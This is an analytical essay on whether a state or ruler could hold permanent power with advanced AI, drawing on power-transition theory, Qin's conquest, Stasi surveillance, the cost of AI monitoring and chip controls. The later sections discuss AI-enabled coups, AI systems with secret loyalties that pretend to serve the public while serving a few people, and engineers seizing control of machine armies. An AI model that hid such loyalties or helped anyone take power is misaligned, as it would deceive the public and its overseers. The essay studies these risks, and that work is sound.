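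In his power transition theory, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that a leader can lose its place without overspending or making any mistake. Countries industrialise at different times, so a populous country that starts late may overtake a smaller one that started early. An economy one-tenth the size of the leader's that grows six percentage points a year faster will catch up in about 38 years. Organski expected war to be most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level, though Chan points out that the United States overtook Britain peacefully.

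Organski's process requires the follower to grow faster than the leader. In Davidson's model of growth after AGI, the leader grows faster unless the follower can copy it quickly. If that model is right, the most common way for a state to lose its lead would disappear. The costs that Gilpin describes could still rise, because a dominant state would have to protect itself from everyone else.

### Britain's lead, and whether empire pays

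Britain's example shows that a state can lead the world with little military spending if it does not try to rule it. Gilpin quotes an estimate that Britain spent less than £30 million a year on its armed forces in the 1860s. In real terms, this was 1 to 2% of average American military spending in the 1950s and early 1960s. Britain was then the main industrial centre of the world economy, exchanging manufactured goods for food and raw materials.

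Britain had no advantage on land comparable to its advantage at sea. Lind (2024) compared the great powers of 1820 to 1990 with the leading state of their day, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States afterwards, and found that the median great power had 75% more soldiers than the leader. Britain could protect its sea routes and colonies with its powerful navy, but its army could not have occupied Germany or the United States and stopped them from industrialising.

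From 1870 Britain's trade balance worsened, though income from foreign investments and services covered the gap for decades. By 1914 Britain still had a global navy, but Germany's economy was larger than Britain's, and the American economy was larger than both. Britain had contributed to this by creating an open world economy, which spread growth to new centres through trade, investment and the transfer of technology, as Gilpin says such economies do in the long run.

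The British Empire probably did not repay Britain as a whole for what it cost. In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), the historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback studied the empire's accounts from 1860 to 1912. British taxpayers paid for most of its defence, while self-governing colonies such as Canada contributed little. The gains went largely to investors. An empire that loses money for the country as a whole can still last a long time if the people who profit from it have more political influence than those who pay for it.

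Conquering an industrial country can be more profitable than many writers had assumed. They thought a modern economy was hard to loot because it depends on skilled people who won't work well for an invader. Peter Liberman challenged this in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), partly by examining the German occupation of Western Europe in the Second World War. Germany took large quantities of money, goods and labour with relatively few troops. Liberman concluded that conquest can pay if the occupier is ruthless enough to suppress resistance, and that modern transport and communications make resistance easier to suppress.

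Germany's conquests were profitable, but the coalition that formed against its aggression still defeated it. The occupation also lasted only a few years, so it is weak evidence of what several generations of repression would cost. A conqueror with advanced AI might profit more, because automated factories have no workers who could strike. But a defender who expected to lose could erase the software and wreck the chips, leaving the conqueror with something much less valuable than an intact coal mine or a trained workforce.

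### How often balancing works

Most of the evidence that weaker states hold strong ones in check comes from Europe since about 1500. Waltz believed the pattern was universal. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, object that scholars developed balancing theory to explain modern Europe, so European history cannot show that it works elsewhere. They and their contributors therefore examined other systems:

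- Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC
- the Greek city-states and Persia
- the rise of Rome
- ancient India
- China before its unification
- the Americas from 1400 to 1800
- East Asia from 1300 to 1900

They count a system as balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and they rank the others by how much authority the strongest state has over the rest, up to empire. This lets them compare Waltz's hypothesis, which implies that systems are usually balanced, with one they associate with Gilpin, that one state usually stands above the rest. Kaufman and colleagues also use a larger dataset that covers most of known international history. They conclude that much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power fails outside Europe.

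Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* likewise lists classical Greece, the ancient Middle East, China, India and the classical Maya as systems in which domination triumphed. These cases refute the claim that balancing always works, but they don't show that the winners were secure. Assyria came to dominate the Middle East, but Babylonians and Medes joined forces and destroyed its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC.

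The East Asian case is closer to lasting dominance. China remained the leading state of its region for most of the period from 1300 to 1900, and its neighbours often sent tribute instead of forming alliances against it. But the Ming dynasty replaced the Mongols in 1368, and the Manchus, who came from beyond the Great Wall, took Beijing in 1644. A country can therefore keep its lead through several changes of government, but this would do little for someone who wants to lock in their own rule or values.

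### How Qin overcame its rivals

The Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC fought wars and formed alliances much as European states did two thousand years later. Qin was one of the weaker states in the mid-fourth century BC, but by 221 BC it had conquered all the others.

Hui's explanation begins with what she calls self-strengthening reforms. A state that builds a national army, collects its own taxes and appoints officials on merit can raise more troops, supply them further from home and govern the land they capture. That land brings in more taxes and recruits for the next campaign. In Gilpin's theory, a state stops expanding when the costs of expansion exceed the benefits. Qin's reforms lowered the costs and raised the benefits, so Qin could expand much further before reaching that point.

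Qin's rivals faced the usual problem of balancing coalitions, which is that each member prefers to leave the fighting to the others. Hui writes that a threatened state's alternatives to resisting include staying neutral, relying on others, appeasing the aggressor and joining it. Every state that chooses one of these makes resistance harder for the rest. Qin encouraged such choices with bribery and deception, broke up the alliances against it and attacked its enemies separately. Qi stood aside while Qin destroyed the other five major states, and then surrendered.

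*Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe* (Hui, 2010) describes the opposite outcome in Europe, where no state came to dominate and small states usually survived. Hui attributes much of the difference to how European rulers paid for war. They often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices, which produced armies quickly without building an administration capable of running a continent. She thinks neither outcome was inevitable, because would-be conquerors and their targets both have strategies that can succeed.

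After 221 BC, Qin had no major rival in the Chinese world. The First Emperor died in 210 BC, and courtiers replaced his chosen heir with a son who was easier to control. Revolts broke out the following year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC. The conscription and harsh laws that had helped Qin win its wars also gave millions of new subjects a reason to rebel.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI could remove four causes of instability, including succession and rebellion. An ageless ruler with loyal machine soldiers might well have survived what ended the Qin. The Qin conquest still had lasting effects, because the Han dynasty reunited China within a few years, kept much of Qin's system of government, and ruled for most of the next four centuries. But Qin's institutions survived under its enemies, which is the opposite of what a ruler seeking permanent power would want.

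### The dispute over American primacy

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States became the only superpower. Scholars call this unipolarity. Christopher Layne, a realist, predicted in 1993 that it would be brief. He expected that other states would balance against American power and that new great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010, with Japan and Germany as likely candidates. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for that to happen. He expected American supremacy to persist for decades, according to *Is the US Stronger than China?* (Policy Tensor, 2023).

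Japan and Germany have the economies of great powers but have not built armed forces to match. China has done both. Lind measured how strong past great powers were relative to the leading state, and then applied the same measures to China:

| Measure, as a share of the leading state's | Middle half of great powers, 1820–1990 | Median | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GDP) | 17–45% | 27% | 130% |
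| Output multiplied by output per person | 8–28% | 15% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 48% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 88–267% | 175% | 153% |

Lind concludes that the world has two superpowers again. She thinks overtaking the United States is the wrong benchmark for China, because the Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades with less than half its economic output.

The 130% figure adjusts for lower prices in China. At market exchange rates, China's output in 2023 was $19.4 trillion, about 72% of the United States' $26.9 trillion. The adjusted figure better reflects how many soldiers and ships China can pay for at home, and the market figure better reflects what it can buy abroad.

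Wohlforth and his colleague Stephen Brooks still think the American lead is large. In 2016 they argued that it had become harder for countries to rise, because economic growth "no longer translates as directly into military power" (quoted in Dartmouth's *The Once and Future Superpower (‘Foreign Affairs’)*, 2016). Modern weapons take decades of experience to design and build. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth listed 13 kinds of equipment, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport planes, that allow the United States to control the air, the open sea and space. China had less than 20% of the American level in eight of them. It also earned less than a tenth as much as the United States from licensing its inventions abroad.

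Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, replied that a great power has never needed to equal the leader, only to have technology good enough to influence the leader's decisions and fight well in a war. He added that the United States can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and that its efforts to enlist India and Japan against China would be unnecessary if it still dominated the world alone. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that by this standard even Ukraine would count as a great power, and the world would always have been multipolar.

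Brooks and Wohlforth have also adjusted their view. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), they called unipolarity a totally inadequate concept for tracking how America's position had changed since 1991. By 2023 they were describing the world as partially unipolar.

Wohlforth's forecast has held up better so far. The United States had no clear equal by the date Layne expected new great powers to emerge, and no alliance of major powers has formed against it. Layne was right that uneven growth would produce a serious challenger, though it took longer than he expected and the challenger was not one of those he had emphasised. The American share of world output has hardly changed, from about 26% in 1990 by Tepper's figure to about 25% now. China has gained share mostly from countries other than the United States, so a leader can face a much stronger rival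 without shrinking relative to the world as a whole.

The United States was never close to being a singleton. Even in the 1990s, when few doubted American primacy, Iraq, Serbia and North Korea all defied it. The dispute over unipolarity is about how far ahead the strongest state is, and a state can be very far ahead without being able to govern the others.

### How far this carries over to AI

Lind's figures suggest that a leader would need about 85% of world output before it could ignore all other countries combined. At about that share, their total output would drop below 17% of the leader's, the bottom of the range in which most past great powers fell. A country could start to outgrow the rest at Davidson's threshold of just over half of world output, but even at 60% it would still face a bloc two-thirds its size. The comparison assumes that output translates into power as it did in the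 past, and that the other countries would work together. A smaller share might be enough if AI gave the leader far better weapons, or if its rivals failed to unite, as Qin's did.

Past leaders also usually lacked the means or the will to stop others from growing. Britain invested in countries that later overtook it. After 1945 the United States paid for much of the reconstruction of Western Europe and Japan, and despite its nuclear monopoly it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the United States has to accommodate the economic growth of China and other major competitors if it wants to keep its military lead. An AI leader that could easily disable rival projects would not have to accommodate its competitors' growth. A leader able and willing to suppress its competitors is therefore less likely to lose its lead than the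 record of past hegemons suggests.

States that tried to subdue all their rivals are a closer comparison, and their results are mixed. Qin succeeded and Rome conquered the Mediterranean, but Napoleon and Hitler united most of the other great powers against themselves. A leader that openly used AI to suppress everyone else would probably provoke the same reaction, if the others still had time to respond.

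Some of the internal pressures Gilpin describes would be weaker in an automated economy. Machines don't have to be paid more as the country gets richer, and a wealthy society would not have to persuade its young people to become soldiers. Citizens might still want to spend the national income on themselves, but a ruler who didn't depend on their labour would have less reason to listen to them.

AI could also give rivals less time to respond. Qin took about 135 years to go from relative weakness to complete control, and its neighbours repeatedly tried to unite against it. They failed even though they could see the danger growing for generations. The rivals of an AI leader might have only a few years, and they would first have to agree that the leader was a threat.

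## What it would cost to watch a population and suppress rivals

A ruler that wants to suppress all potential rivals has to watch people, judge which of their actions are dangerous, and use force against those responsible. In the past, each of these jobs took large numbers of officials, informers and soldiers. Electronics has already made watching people much cheaper. AI could take over the judging, and robots could take over the enforcement. If all this cost a few per cent of economic output, a rich ruler could keep paying for it indefinitely.

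### What it took with people

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, came closer than most to watching a whole society. BStU, the German agency that looked after its files, says the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in 1988, together about one East German in 60. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016) uses slightly lower figures for the 1980s, with employees at 0.5% of the population and informers at 1.05%. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that a new study had raised the estimated number of informers from 174,000.

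Informers did much of the watching. They kept their ordinary jobs, met a Stasi officer regularly in secret, and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In a 1967 survey, 23% of them said pressure or coercion had led to their recruitment. The officers judged the reports and preferred quiet punishments, such as having someone dismissed or refused a university place, to trials. Even the Stasi watched relatively few people constantly, and about a third of those lived in a single region with 11% of the population.

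This knowledge did not save the regime. Citizens began occupying Stasi offices in December 1989 and stormed its headquarters in January 1990. The Stasi could use its files to identify the government's opponents, but the government still needed people willing to use force against them.

China probably has the largest surveillance system today. According to its official accounts, it spent about 1.2 trillion yuan on public security in 2017, more than it spent on its armed forces. That was about 1.5% of GDP, or roughly $130 a person. The figure includes ordinary police, courts and prisons as well as political control, and it leaves out surveillance paid for from other budgets, so it is only a rough guide to what it costs to watch a large population.

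Military planners measure enforcement by the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995) collects these ratios for countries at peace and for campaigns against insurgents. The last column below shows the force each ratio would require for a world population of eight billion, and the table includes the Stasi's full-time staff for comparison.

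| Case | Per 1,000 people | Same ratio for the world |
|---|---|---|
| United States, sworn police | 2.3 | 18 million |
| East Germany, Stasi employees | 5 | 40 million |
| Punjab, campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 | 46 million |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 53 million |
| Malaya, 1952, and Northern Ireland | 20 | 160 million |

Quinlivan calls his cases suggestive rather than definitive. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, tested the idea statistically on 41 campaigns. They estimated that a force of 16 per 1,000 residents had a 50% chance of success and a force of 40 had a 75% chance. The result depends on their decisions to count only people living where the fighting took place and to score a campaign as a success if the insurgents failed to win militarily, even when nobody won. Researchers who made other choices did not find the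 same relationship. Three governments in the sample lost with more than 50 per 1,000, so larger forces improve a ruler's chances but leave them far short of the certainty that very long rule would need.

The number of troops needed may also depend more on the number of insurgents than on the size of the population. McGrath, who studied seven military operations from the past century, showed that the popular standard of 20 per 1,000 people rests on questionable assumptions. The Dupuy Institute, which analyses military history, studied 83 cases and found that the outcome closely followed the number of troops per insurgent. Governments with more than ten nearly always won. But Quinlivan quotes a British writer on the Malayan campaign who called such ratios a dangerous illusion.

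The two measures call for forces of very different sizes. Against 1,000 rebels scattered around the world, ten troops per rebel would mean 10,000 troops, while 20 per 1,000 inhabitants would mean 160 million. Governments have needed the larger force mainly because they didn't know who the rebels were and had to guard everyone. A ruler who could find plotters early might need a force much closer to the smaller number. Spending more on surveillance could therefore save far more on enforcement, though the historical insurgencies don't prove this, since none of those governments could see everything.

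### What surveillance does to the people watched

Surveillance can also make a society poorer. The Stasi's regional offices chose how heavily to spy, while the government in Berlin set economic policy for the whole country. Counties on opposite sides of a regional border could therefore have similar economies but different numbers of informers. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) used these differences to estimate the effects of the spying after reunification. People in places with more informers trusted each other and their institutions less. They also earned less, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed.

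The 2016 version estimates that if a county in the most heavily spied-on quarter had had as few informers as one in the least spied-on quarter, its long-term unemployment rate would have been 0.84 percentage points lower. People in heavily watched counties reported fewer close friends and did less voluntary work. According to IZA's *The Long Shadow of Stasi Spying*, a summary of a still earlier version, these counties also produced fewer patents and lost more of their population.

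Lichter and colleagues suggest that modern surveillance does similar harm. That is possible, but a Stasi informer was often a friend or colleague, and a camera gives people less reason to distrust their neighbours. The economic damage would also matter less to a ruler whose factories and laboratories ran on AI. If a regime still needed human inventors, the damage could contribute to the slow decay that Hanson predicts.

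*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-Opt?* (2021) found that digital surveillance led local governments in China to spend more on security and arrest more activists, while spending less on public services. Xu argues that a government that can identify its real opponents no longer has to spend money to win everyone's support. Security spending may have risen because surveillance gave the police more people to arrest. Neither study shows that surveillance can prevent every serious challenge, which is much harder than reducing the number of protests.

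### The price of an artificial watcher

Tracking a person's movements is already cheap. Schneier on Security's *The Changing Cost of Surveillance* (2014) gives an estimate that assigning officers to follow a suspect costs 28 times as much as tracking him by GPS. But a suspect's location doesn't show what he is saying or building.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks how civilisation could survive if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city and the instructions spread. His answer includes an imagined surveillance system, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If the activity looks suspicious, the recording goes to an officer at a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a police unit or a drone.

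Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person a year, watching everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output, or slightly more than 1% at market exchange rates. He thinks savings from lower crime might cover the cost. The $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall, and he doesn't estimate what such a system would cost today. He also doesn't recommend building one. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, which is what a permanent ruler would want from it.

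In that scheme AI only filters the recordings, and people make the decisions. *AGI and Lock-in* considers more thorough surveillance, in which an AI with human-level intelligence watches each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year, to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together could probably do at least as much processing as a human brain. Renting that many for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's output in 2022.

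| Price of brain-scale computing | Cost per person a year | Cost for the world | Share of 2022 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour | $87,600 | $700 trillion | 700% |
| $1 an hour | $8,760 | $70 trillion | 70% |
| 10 cents an hour | $876 | $7 trillion | 7% |
| 1.6 cents an hour | $140 | $1.1 trillion | 1.1% |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would take about eight years at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one. Recent prices look closer to the slower rate. In 2025 cloud companies commonly rented out Nvidia's H100, a chip roughly three times as fast as the A100, for $2 to $3 an hour. At those prices the same computing power cost $5 to $8 an hour, so a watcher for everyone would still have cost at least $350 trillion a year.

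Electricity would be an obstacle even if the chips were free. Eight A100s draw up to 3.2 kilowatts, so eight billion sets would need about 26 terawatts, seven to eight times what the world generates. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so much more efficient hardware is physically possible, but nobody knows how soon engineers could build it.

A ruler could cut computing costs a hundredfold, without better hardware, by having a simple program do the routine watching and a human-level AI look at each person for only 14 minutes a day. At the 2022 price, $140 a year would have paid for a little over two minutes a day of the human-level AI's time. AI might also make the world much richer, so that surveillance would take a smaller share of output. A dominant institution could therefore probably afford to watch all its human subjects, though not at present prices and not necessarily soon after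 AGI arrives.

Watching AI subjects could take a much larger share of computing power than watching people. A rich economy could run far more AI systems than there are people, so giving each person an AI watcher would use a shrinking share of those systems as the economy grew. But if every AI that might be disloyal needed a watcher of similar ability, the ruler would have to use as much computing power to watch its AI subjects as they used themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also point out that a watcher may not understand the plans of a more capable AI, so the ruler might have to ban any AI more capable than its own. Ensuring that few unreliable AIs existed would take fewer resources than watching them.

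### False alarms and missed plots

Watching everyone produces far more innocent suspects than guilty ones. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting against the ruler, and a test wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. Even if the test catches every plotter, only about one suspect in 8,000 is guilty, because it also flags about eight million innocent people.

Repeating the test makes this worse. If it ran every day and its errors were random, about 30% of the population would come under suspicion at least once a year.

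Bostrom thinks that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio, a single test to find 1,000 plotters among 8 billion people could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 80,000.

A ruler could instead test the suspects again. A second test with the same error rate would reduce eight million innocent suspects to 8,000 if its errors were independent of the first test's. Often they wouldn't be, because any test may flag a chemist or a locksmith. The ruler could then have an AI investigate each case. At $10 an hour, spending an hour on each of the eight million suspects would cost $80 million, which is almost nothing on this scale. Human officers would need a million eight-hour shifts to do the same work. AI would therefore make false alarms cheap to sort out, though a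 ruler that cared little about its subjects could punish every suspect without investigating.

Missed plots are a greater threat to lasting rule. If the system had a 99% chance of catching each of 1,000 independent plotters, its chance of catching all of them would be about one in 23,000. Most who escaped would achieve nothing, but some technologies might let a very small group do enormous damage. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a ruler would have to keep its annual risk of losing power below about 0.7 in a million. If it faced ten potentially fatal plots a year, it could miss no more than about seven in every 100 million.

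*AGI and Lock-in* argues that this may be achievable because a serious attempt to bring down a worldwide institution would probably need a long series of actions, many of them obviously dangerous. If a plot took 20 steps and each had an independent 50% chance of exposing it, about one plot in a million would go undetected.

But the steps might not be independent. Plotters who found a room with no sensors, or a flaw in the software that classified their behaviour, could hide all 20 steps in the same way. Blind spots would then matter more to the ruler than the average quality of its surveillance. The ruler could look for them by paying agents to stage fake plots, but it would find only the kinds it had thought to test for.

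### How little a ruler might need to control

A ruler may not need to know most of what its subjects do, as long as it can stop them from arming against it or leaving its territory. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that it is harder to estimate how little control would be enough than to judge whether total control is possible.

A much stronger ruler would need little surveillance to notice a group trying to build an army that could resist it. Weapons of mass destruction are more difficult, since somebody might make one in a small laboratory, and the ruler might have to watch people closely to prevent that. But a free society facing the same danger would have to do so too, so this surveillance isn't peculiar to permanent rule. The ruler could also stop policing departures once it controlled all the reachable resources in space.

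A ruler might occasionally have to control ideas as well, either to keep its AI agents loyal or because it relied on a weak but dependable kind of AI and would be in danger if anyone invented a better one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruler could probably avoid both problems. If it couldn't, it would have to watch what scientists and philosophers were thinking about, which is much more demanding than watching laboratories and launch sites.

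Enforcement would also cost less. If a robot guard cost $50,000 a year to own and run, guarding the world at the ratio of guards to people that Britain used in Malaya would cost $8 trillion a year, or about 8% of world output in 2022. At the ratio of American police to people, it would cost less than 1%.

Only a ruler who already governs everywhere can make these savings. Bostrom notes that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone. A single country outside a ruler's control would likewise endanger the ruler, because it could shelter enemies and let them build whatever they liked. A state that leads the world in AI but doesn't rule it therefore needs a way to control what happens in other countries.

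### Chips as a point of control

Occupying a large rival would take far too many human soldiers to be practical. At 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, occupying China would take 28 million. Quinlivan concluded that some countries have too many people for any outside force to stabilise. A leader might instead leave a rival's population alone and only prevent the rival from building powerful AI.

Computer chips are the most promising thing to control. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on ASML's machines. A leader that controlled the factories could record where each chip went. Large data centres use as much power as a city, so they are hard to hide. Inspecting a few thousand of them would take far less work than watching eight billion people. Chips also wear out, so a rival that could not buy new ones would gradually lose its computing power.

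This control weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number every year. After five years it would take about 3,000, and after ten years about 100, which would fit in an ordinary building. If the threshold for inspection stays the same, more and more dangerous projects will fall below it. If the leader keeps lowering the threshold, it will eventually have to inspect universities, small companies and perhaps people's homes.

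Running a model usually takes far less hardware than training it, so a rival that could steal or download a trained model might not need a large data centre. Chips already in circulation when the controls began would still be available, and developers could spread a project across many small sites, though this would slow it down.

Better methods would also help the leader, whose larger stock of chips would still let it run far more copies of an equally good AI. Controlling chips should therefore remain quite effective at stopping another country from becoming its equal. It would do much less to stop a small group from using AI to design a weapon or find a flaw in the leader's software, since the group might need only a few copies of a good enough model.

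The leader could preserve its control of chips by banning research into more efficient AI, but researchers can do some of that work with pen and paper. To enforce the ban, the leader would have to watch researchers, including those in other countries. A policy meant to avoid mass surveillance could therefore require it, at least for people with the relevant skills.

### Whether a contented population needs watching

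Rulers could need less surveillance and suppression if they gave people less reason to rebel. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill writes that a ruler could leave designed citizens unwatched only if the ruler knew for certain that they would never rebel.

Gaining that certainty would take resources, but perhaps few per citizen if the citizens were AIs. A ruler could examine one design very thoroughly, test it in simulated crises and then copy it a billion times, though all the copies would share any flaw that the tests missed. Biological people would each need separate checks, because their genes and experiences differ.

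Ordinary contentment is even less reliable. A popular government in a prosperous country would face fewer plots and could manage with fewer police, but it could still have enemies. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Making everyone else happy would not stop them, though it might make their neighbours more willing to report them.

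Even a ruler with a perfectly loyal population would have reason to watch the machines. In MacAskill's scheme for enforcing a constitution for ever, the AIs have to look out for attempts to build military or police systems that do not obey the constitution. A ruler with loyal subjects could do without most of the neck tags and informers, but would still have to inspect laboratories, data centres and its own security forces.

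## Whether a ruler's agents and successors would stay loyal

Dictators have had more to fear from their own officials and officers than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. He left out those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process, such as an election or hereditary succession, and could establish what happened to 303 of the rest.

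| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are members of the leader's inner circle, government or security forces. Svolik calls any removal of a leader by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers take part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 counts as one.

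Insiders can also decide whether an uprising succeeds. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, who ordered his security forces to disperse it. When protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and a military court soon had him shot.

Coups have become less common. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s. In the decade to 2012 the share was below 10%, while the share who fell amid revolts had risen from 4% to 12% since the end of the Cold War. These percentages are not comparable with Svolik's, because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count every way of leaving office, including elections and natural deaths. They think coups have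 likely declined because there are fewer military regimes and because Western governments have suspended aid to countries where plotters overthrew an elected government. A world ruler could not count on foreign governments to discourage plotters in this way.

An autocrat's system of rule often survives his fall. Between 1950 and 2012, only 20% of autocrats' departures led to democracy, and only 10% of successful coups did. Coups are therefore a greater danger to a ruler who wants to stay in power himself than to a party that wants to keep power whoever leads it.

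### Why allies turn on rulers

A dictator needs generals, officials and party leaders, who all have their own aims. This is a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims and not their own. An employer can take a dishonest agent to court, but Svolik points out that in a dictatorship no independent authority can enforce a bargain between the ruler and his allies, and either side may resort to violence. If the ruler takes more than his share of power, the allies' only effective defence is the threat to replace him.

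The threat of rebellion doesn't always restrain a ruler. He can increase his power a little at a time, and at each step his allies may hesitate because they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed. If he gets away with this often enough, they lose the ability to stop him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat and thinks few dictators get that far. Those who do rarely fall to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, foreign troops overthrew Saddam Hussein, and Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century before retiring.

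An army of obedient machines could make a ruler an established autocrat as soon as it was strong enough to defeat everyone else. He might therefore be in most danger while machines were replacing his soldiers, when his allies could still remove him and would probably know that they would soon lose that power.

Svolik's figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer a ruler could last with loyal machines. Suppose each cause of removal in the table occurs independently and at a constant rate. If the machines prevented every coup, a ruler would last about three times as long on average before someone forced him out. If they also put down every uprising, and the ruler could ignore public pressure and survive every assassination attempt, only foreign intervention could remove him, and he would last about 19 times as long as he would facing all the causes. A ruler of the whole world would not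 face foreign intervention either, but his machines might malfunction or change sides, and Svolik's data on human rulers cannot be used to estimate that risk.

### When a ruler dies

A secure dictator still has to leave power to someone, as Caplan points out in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter on whether a stable totalitarian world order could emerge. He thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet and Chinese regimes. In highlights from the chapter that appeared on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Communist parties still ruled both countries, but their new leaders had different aims.

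Choosing an heir carefully doesn't solve the problem, because an ambitious subordinate who disagrees with the ruler has good reason to hide it until he takes over. An heir can also die first. Hafez al-Asad of Syria groomed his eldest son, Basil, who was killed in a car accident in 1994. Asad then called his second son, Bashar, home from London, where he was training as an eye doctor, and spent his last years eliminating people who might challenge the new heir.

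Caplan's argument is about unusually secure rulers such as Stalin and Mao, for whom death mattered much more than for most dictators. The median dictator in Svolik's data served only three and a half years. Sandberg's estimate in *AGI and Lock-in*, that ending ageing would give the average dictator only about four more years in power, may therefore understate how much succession matters for secure rulers.

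A simple model shows how both could be right. Suppose a dictator will die 25 years after taking power unless someone removes him first, and the risk of removal is the same every year.

| Yearly risk of removal | Average years in power | Average without ageing | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 6% | 13 | 17 | 4 |
| 1% | 22 | 100 | 78 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 1,000 | 975 |

If a ruler's yearly risk of being overthrown is about 6%, the gain from a longer life is close to Sandberg's estimate. At 0.1%, almost nothing but ageing limits his time in power. A longer life therefore adds little to the rule of a dictator whose generals might overthrow him, but a great deal to the rule of one who relies on loyal machines. If AI provided both longer life and loyal machines, the combined effect would be much larger than that of either alone.

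### Ruling without human supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could remove the need for human support in seizing power. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and enough refusals can defeat them. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, an order that machines obedient to the plotters would not have refused.

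The three describe several ways a small group could exploit AI. The heads of an AI project might replace their employees with systems loyal only to them, leaving nobody to object or inform the public. A group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan strategy, write propaganda and find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. In the extreme case, one person might command millions of superintelligent systems.

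AI could also have secret loyalties. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the report's comparison with a human spy, in which an AI pretends to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of a few people. A spy has to recruit accomplices one by one, but a country's entire AI workforce might descend from a handful of systems, so someone who tampered with those few could gain control of the rest.

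*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems so that no group has them to itself. These measures would make it harder to seize power, but a ruler who had already seized it could use the same audits and refusals to protect himself from another coup.

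Hadshar has since warned that gradual changes could concentrate power as dangerously as a coup. AI might increase economic inequality and make it harder for people to understand what is happening, until a few people control the most important political and economic decisions. Soldiers and officials know during a coup that they are choosing whether to obey, but a ruler who takes over gradually might stop needing them before anyone gives them an order they have reason to refuse.

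### A contest among those who control the machines

Replacing soldiers with AI would leave fewer people able to overthrow a ruler, but each of them would be more powerful. Unlike a general, who needs other officers to follow him, an engineer who could change which orders the machines accept might be able to act alone. The ruler's technical staff could therefore carry out the kind of "snap coup" that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes.

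Suppose ten people could each redirect the ruler's army of machines without help, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The ruler's yearly risk of losing control is then almost 10%. If any change needed the approval of six of the ten, and each had an independent 1% chance of being willing, the risk would fall to about one in five billion. But conspirators recruit one another, so their decisions would not be independent. The ruler would also be back to sharing power with allies who could combine against him.

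A ruler could keep all authority over the AI system himself, but someone might steal or forge his credentials. He would also need a way to repair the system if he fell ill or lost access, and anyone who could repair it might be able to take it over. Bostrom expects human conspirators to fear that their allies will later shut them out, and that fear would be well founded in a small group that controlled every weapon.

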